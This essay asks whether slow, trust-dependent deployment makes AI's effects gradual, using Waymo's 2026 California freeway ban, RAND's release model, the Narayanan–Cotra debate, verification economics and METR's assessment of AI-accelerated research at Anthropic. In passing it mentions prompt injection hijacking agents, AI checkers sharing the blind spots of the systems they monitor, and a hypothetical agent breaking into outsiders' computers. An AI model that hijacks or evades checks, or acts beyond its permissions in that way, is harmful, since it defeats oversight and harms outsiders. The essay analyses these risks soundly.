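California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Nobody had been hurt, but on November 5 three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

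TechSpot had already reported by July that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 cars for driving into freeway construction zones. Like most driverless-car recalls, this one concerned software, which a company can change in every car at once. Because the cars share a program, a fault can also affect the whole fleet, and on November 5 it affected three cars at the same place. The DMV said Waymo's corrective actions had not stopped the incursions.

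Waymo responded by pausing all its freeway rides, which affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt to freeway rides in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). As of November 18, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Fortune, November 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By November 30, the company had also issued two safety recalls on one day, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

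The DMV acted on these near misses before anyone died, much as aviation regulators act on engine shutdowns. It withdrew only the permission that Waymo's record didn't support, since 271 million miles on city streets are little evidence of how its cars handle a closed freeway lane. The ban may lead passengers to travel by freeway in more dangerous cars instead, but nobody has enough data on driverless freeway travel to know.

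### Does waiting for better cars cost lives?

In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and David Groves argued that driverless cars should go on sale once they are somewhat safer than the average driver, rather than when they are nearly perfect. They compared the two policies in a model of US road deaths.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
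| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with people | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of US travel | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves about 520,000 more lives in this example because the cars have more time to replace human drivers, and the extra miles help developers make the cars about 90% safer than those drivers by 2035. Across 500 scenarios, early release always saved more lives in the long run, and usually in the near term too.

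The result depends partly on how much developers learn from public use. If they could improve the cars almost as fast with simulations and small fleets, they could release safer cars without a 20-year delay. The model also assumes that the cars' true safety is known. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a developer would need about 51 billion miles of driving to show that its cars cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers do. A government could therefore adopt the early-release policy with no way to tell whether a particular car met the standard. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for testing this.

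A car that is only 10% safer than average could also be a poor choice for a careful driver. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers caused all of these while driving very few miles, everyone else's death rate would be about 59% of the average. A sober driver who switched to a car with a death rate of 90% of the average would then face about one and a half times their previous risk. This overstates the problem, because alcohol doesn't cause every crash in which it is present, but it shows that early release helps most if the worst drivers switch first. Early release would also expose pedestrians, who never agreed to the trial, to the cars' new kinds of mistakes.

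Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. So far, the backlash has mostly hurt the company responsible. Cruise closed, but Waymo expanded and drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that he had not influenced the research.

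By the time its service became large, Waymo had far exceeded the 10% standard, at least for injuries. The case for letting its cars expand on city streets is therefore much stronger than the case for a new company that has driven a few thousand miles. The argument for early release is also no reason to release cars before fixing a known fault, such as the one that sends them into construction zones.

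### What the public thinks

In annual surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then fell to 61% in 2025. In 2025, 13% said they would trust one. The 2023 survey came months before the Cruise crash, so the crash can't explain the rise.

Opinion seems more favorable where people see the cars every day. In polls by GrowSF, a local political group, support for driverless taxis in San Francisco rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in July 2025. Between the two polls, Waymo grew rapidly there and Cruise stopped operating, so residents may have been responding to better service as well as to familiarity.

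Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. In the study mentioned earlier, people wanted the cars to be about four to five times as safe as human drivers. By its own figures, Waymo has five to six times fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so it may already meet that standard for injuries, though not yet for deaths.

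A driverless taxi company, like an early carmaker, needs enough willing customers but doesn't need most people to trust it. Waymo found enough willing passengers to give 1.5 million rides in California in a month. But a regulator can stop Waymo's whole fleet with one order, whereas no official in the 1920s could have done that to millions of privately owned cars.

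## Does slow deployment make AI's effects gradual?

Driverless taxis have spread city by city under the eye of regulators, while ordinary cars filled the roads before Congress set any safety standards. In both cases, the technology improved over many years. The delay argument is about a harder case, in which AI capability jumps abruptly and the effects still arrive gradually. It has four premises:

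1. A new capability arrives less reliable than its costly uses require, or at least unproven.
2. The people and firms that would bear the cost of errors therefore wait.
3. Checking and track records take human attention and real time, so nobody can shorten the wait much.
4. The uses that matter most are of this kind.

Nobody seems to have made exactly this argument, but most of it comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that in a broad range of fields, AI advances come into use decades after they are invented, largely for safety reasons. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, developed the tool. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

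The same month, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan debated the idea in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, at the time and now works at METR. Narayanan argued that an agent has to learn many unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organizations. He said this limits the speed of progress because the data take time to collect and few customers want an agent to fail on their tasks while it learns.

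His current view is broader. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also want to study the obstacles and find ways to shorten the delays. For instance, if clinical trials delay new cures more than drug discovery does, they want to know how to make trials faster.

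### Reliability could come with the new skill

In the Asterisk conversation, Cotra suggested that AI systems lack one or two particular skills, such as noticing and correcting their own errors or learning from few examples, and that they might become reliable once they gain those skills. Cotra doubts that the systems already have excellent skills and only need years of work to become reliable.

If an agent that fails at 10% of its tasks learns to catch and fix 99 of every 100 errors, its failure rate drops to 0.1%. If a success is worth 10 and an error costs 1,000, the agent goes from losing an average of 91 per task to earning about 9. It would gain reliability along with the new skill, so the first premise would be false for that job.

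Developers might also teach these skills with little practice in real organizations. Cotra imagined that ten million practice runs on video games could reduce the number of real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer or an engineer from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his speed limit if it worked. He also accepted that a gap between capability and reliability doesn't have to last long, although he thought it probably would. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, people expected useful agents within a week. Developers then ran into unreliability, missing context, high costs and prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an agent reads hijack it.

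The two agreed to test whether a small team could build an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was slow and expensive because it checked everything three times. Narayanan would find such an agent very convincing, since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He had seen no sign that extra computing power alone could make agents reliable. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues did use extra computing power to solve the Towers of Hanoi reliably, but each move in that puzzle has one right answer, unlike most decisions about a wedding.

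Later evidence is inconclusive. On METR's software tasks, reliability seems to improve some time after capability does, but Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability lags behind capability, and agents still miss many of their own mistakes. Error correction seems to be improving gradually.

Even if a model were reliable on the day of its release, users would need a track record to know that. Cotra's objection to the delay argument is therefore strongest for ordinary office work, where a short trial would be enough, and weakest for rare and dangerous work.

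### Firms may deploy without checking

The second premise is that those who would bear the errors wait. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect many firms to go ahead without checking. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) Their model ranks every task in the economy from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. The cost of automating task *i* is:

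*c*ₐ = *i*/*K*

Here *K* combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. AI is the cheaper way to do a task when this cost is below the wage *w*. The cost of verifying the result is:

*c*ₕ = *wt*/*S*

In the model, *t* is the time before an error comes to light and *S* is the checker's experience. A programmer's software reports some errors within milliseconds, while a bad investment in a startup may take years to show. A longer wait costs more in the model because someone remains responsible for the outcome throughout. A firm can afford the check if it costs less than *B*, the most the firm would pay for safety.

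Together, the two costs divide work into four zones.

| | The check is affordable | The check costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs less than a worker | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI costs more than a worker | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Computing power grows quickly, so the cost of automating falls quickly. The cost of checking falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on people's time and experience. Suppose firms can afford to check 40% of tasks at every level of difficulty, and AI is cheaper than a worker for half of all tasks. Then 20% of tasks are in the safe zone and 30% are in the risk zone. If *K* doubles, AI becomes cheaper than a worker for every task, and the safe zone grows to 40% of tasks and the risk zone to 60%.

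Catalini and colleagues argue that competition will push firms to use AI in the risk zone too, because a firm that does so keeps the savings while much of the harm falls on other people. If they are right, expensive checking would make AI use more dangerous without delaying it.

The cost curves don't prove that firms behave this way. They assume that firms automate a task as soon as AI costs less than the wage, so they leave out firms that prefer to wait. Under the break-even rule, a firm that pays for all of its errors will wait until the system is reliable enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who pays for errors, and many victims never claim compensation.

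Slow feedback also weakens the incentive to wait. A startup that expects a 50% chance of going out of business before an error comes to light will count only half of the loss. If it gains $10 from each success and each error costs $1,000, the highest error rate it will accept rises from about 1% to about 2%.

Both kinds of behavior are common. Lawyers keep filing citations that AI invented, but hospitals held back on adopting electronic records when the legal risk rose. The second premise seems sound for organizations with a lot to lose and a realistic chance of having to pay, but weak for others.

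Catalini and colleagues also describe how using AI without checking its output could cause sudden harm even if adoption was gradual. Errors would build up unnoticed, then cause harm all at once when an unusual event exposed them. One precedent they cite is Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after overpaying for houses based on its pricing model. Another is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one large sale and buyers disappeared from the US stock market within minutes. Neither case tests the theory, but both show that a system can appear to work well until shortly before it fails.

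Their main remedy is to use liability rules and insurance to make firms pay for the risks they create. If governments did this, more firms would have reason to wait, so whether the second premise holds depends partly on policy.

### How much of the wait machines can remove

The third premise is mostly false for tasks like refunds, formal proofs and many kinds of software, because machines can already do much of the checking and much of the work of building a track record.

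Extra copies of an AI don't help when results take a long time to appear. Ten thousand agents could each choose a startup to invest in today, and it would still take years to learn which choices were good. If a drug causes harm only after five years, it takes a five-year trial to detect it. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, experienced people can shorten the wait by anticipating outcomes, but only if there are enough of them.

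The same model predicts that their number will fall. People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the routine jobs on which beginners used to learn. Let *R* be the time people spend on routine work, *P* the time they spend on deliberate practice, and *d* the share of their experience that fades each year. The change in experience per year is:

*R* + *P* − *dS*

Experience stops changing when *S* equals (*R* + *P*)/*d*. If AI takes over half the routine work and nobody practices instead, experience eventually falls by half. A check then costs twice as much, assuming pay stays the same.

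But experience fades slowly. If 5% of it fades each year, it falls by only about 20% after ten years, which makes a check about 25% more expensive. A shortage of experts could therefore be serious for the next generation without much delaying the use of a model released next year.

Catalini and colleagues are also wary of using AI to check AI. In their model, the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks, so more of the work appears to have passed a check while the systems drift further from what people want. Gorbett and colleagues' measurements suggest the problem is less severe, because the models' errors overlapped only partly. An AI checker can therefore shorten the wait for many jobs, though not for those where a rare shared error would be a disaster.

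The third premise is strongest for rare catastrophes and slow outcomes, but even there the wait isn't fixed. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents computer simulations from replacing more of the testing of new drugs. If simulations improved enough, part of the wait that now seems unavoidable would disappear.

### AI companies can use their own models first

One of the most important uses of AI may be research on AI itself, and the fourth premise fits that use badly. A company can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside has seen it. The company doesn't need customers' trust to do this, and it usually doesn't need a regulator's permission. A failed experiment mostly wastes the company's own time and money, although an agent that broke into other people's computers would harm outsiders too.

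In 2025, Cotra worried that companies would sell just enough products to keep investors interested while they used their best AI to build better AI. When they finally sold their best systems to the rest of the economy, those systems would be far more capable than anything people had prepared for. Narayanan considered this unlikely, because he thought much of the learning had to come from deployment. But he said his views would change substantially if AI systems inside these companies were rapidly gaining wide authority, for example by leading teams and handling purchases.

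METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial outside look at whether AI is speeding up the company's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

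The estimate depends a good deal on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

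METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it. But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon be able to.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the material could help competitors. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent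 further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would mean AI is helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each used to account for half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

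New methods in turn require both researchers' work and experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of work, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The model is very rough, and Cotra didn't take part in the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed. Still, her estimate suggests how heavily one company may already rely on AI it hasn't released.

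Forecasters disagree about what will happen next. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They expect an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human team by the end of 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

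Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks it is far from inevitable that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speedup has already disproved the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold researchers back, but the shortage could still become a problem once AI has made the researchers' own work very cheap. Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful about AI's ability to do the research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, and in their tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote.

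METR's assessment is good evidence that at least one important use of AI didn't have to wait for outside trust or permission. It only partly meets Narayanan's condition for changing his mind, because it measured how fast Anthropic's models improve, not how much authority they have. Faster AI research also doesn't make hospitals buy AI products. Narayanan predicted in 2025 that the effects outside AI companies would be gradual whatever happened inside them, and METR's findings don't contradict him. But they suggest that the rest of the economy will have to absorb more and larger gains in capability.

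### Many industries can cross their thresholds together

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that AI's effects will come later, and those effects could still be sudden.

Suppose an AI's error rate starts at 8% and halves every six months. Five industries will each adopt it once errors are rare enough.

| Work | Highest acceptable error rate | Month of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Travel refunds | 1.0% | 18 |
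| Invoices | 0.8% | 20 |
| Insurance claims | 0.6% | 22 |
| Customs forms | 0.4% | 26 |
| Payroll | 0.3% | 28 |

For a year and a half, the success rate rises from 92% to 99% and nobody uses the system. Then it rises from 99.0% to 99.7%, and all five industries adopt it within about ten months. The technology improves smoothly throughout, but someone watching only the industries would see no change and then sudden adoption. Individual workers can switch just as abruptly between doing a task by hand and delegating it.

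Requiring a track record delays the rush to adopt but doesn't make it more gradual. If each industry also waits a year to gather evidence, adoption begins in month 30 and ends in month 40, both a year later than without the wait.

The gap between two industries depends on how much their thresholds differ and how fast the AI improves. If the error rate halves every *H* months, and the industries accept error rates of *e*₁ and *e*₂, the gap in months is:

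*H* × log₂(*e*₁/*e*₂)

The tolerable error rate for payroll is less than a third of the rate for travel refunds, so the gap is 1.7 halvings, or about ten months. Thresholds vary much more across the whole economy, from errors in half of all tasks for some jobs to one in 10,000 for others. That gap is 12.3 halvings, which would take about six years at the same pace, or about three years if the error rate halved every three months.

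Adoption will therefore be gradual if work is spread fairly evenly across this range, and sudden if much of it needs about the same reliability. Nobody appears to have measured how the thresholds are distributed. Differences between firms in budgets, software and caution would also make adoption more gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor include these ordinary causes of slow adoption in their wider case, but they are not part of the four premises.

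An abrupt gain in reliability makes the problem worse. If a new model cut the error rate from 8% to 0.3% overnight, it would meet all five industries' thresholds on the same day. Any gradual change after that would have to come from differences in how long each industry took to verify that the model worked. The delay argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that these waits differ widely and don't end together. The history of medicine offers some support for this, since ether spread within a year but antiseptic surgery took decades.

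### How capability that nobody uses can arrive at once

Delays in deployment are most likely to end together when they have the same cause. If a thousand hospitals are waiting for one clinical trial, they can all start buying when the results come out. A court ruling or a new kind of insurance could have the same effect. So could a change to a popular product's default settings, such as Anthropic's change to Claude Code in August.

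Waiting longer to upgrade also makes the eventual jump in capability larger. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a firm that puts off upgrading for a year gets an eightfold increase all at once. Its staff then have to adjust to a system that is much less familiar than it would have been after three smaller upgrades.

Developers also hold capability back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady trend with one jump, at Claude Mythos. Faster progress becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones and run them with far more computing power. Steady progress inside a company can therefore look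 like a jump to outsiders when it releases a model.

A release is still only the start of deployment, though Claude Code's users were letting it work for much longer stretches within months.

Narayanan made a related point about safety measures in the conversation with Cotra. He argued that many proposed measures keep the world out of a dangerous state without preparing anyone for it, so if they fail, they fail suddenly. People who have lived with weaker versions of a problem have built up what he called an "immune system". The same reasoning applies to deployment. Delay prepares firms for stronger systems if they use the time to try AI on small jobs and learn from its mistakes, but not if they ignore it.

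### Capability, the economy and risk can change at different speeds

People who argue about whether AI's effects will be gradual are often answering different questions. One is how fast capability grows, which METR tries to measure. Another is how fast the economy changes, which depends on millions of decisions by firms and workers. A third is how fast serious risks arise, which may depend on only a few people.

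AI capability can grow quickly while the economy changes slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect roughly this combination, so METR's finding of a twofold acceleration doesn't refute their view. Slow adoption by retailers is likewise compatible with the view of Lifland and colleagues. Even a forecast that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by a certain date doesn't imply that it will have replaced white-collar workers by then.

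Similarly, AI can create serious risks before it has spread through the whole economy. Cotra told Narayanan that they were asking almost opposite questions. He was asking how long it would take for AI to do every job, which depends on the most cautious users, such as hospitals and law firms. Cotra was thinking about the first use that causes an explosive change or a disaster, which depends on the least cautious users.

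Suppose a new capability has 100 possible uses, and one begins each month. The average use begins after a little more than four years, and the last after more than eight, so the economy changes gradually. But the first use begins in the first month, and if it is dangerous, delaying the other 99 does not make it any safer.

Criminals are likely to be among the early users because the four limits hardly apply to them. They don't compensate their victims, they have no license to lose, and they often need only a few successes. An airline would reject an agent that failed 99.9% of the time, but a fraudster who used it on 10,000 people would defraud about ten of them and might make money.

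Narayanan agreed that some risks could arrive well before the economy had changed much, and considered pandemics the most worrying. Cotra asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could guide high school students through making a deadly virus. He hoped that earlier tests would give warning, and preferred to control other steps, such as by screening orders for the necessary materials. He could imagine supporting some form of pause if the evidence was strong enough and the pause would really keep the capability from attackers.

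Cotra was less confident that a warning would come in time. Narayanan expected one, partly because he thought progress would be continuous and partly because he thought society could keep it continuous by measuring the right things. For that reason, both supported rules requiring AI companies to disclose how they use their systems internally.

Kapoor and colleagues now call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Slow adoption gives governments time to build resilience, for example by improving the screening of dangerous materials or making software more secure. But governments would have to start before the economic effects were obvious, because the people most likely to misuse a new capability have the least reason to delay using it.
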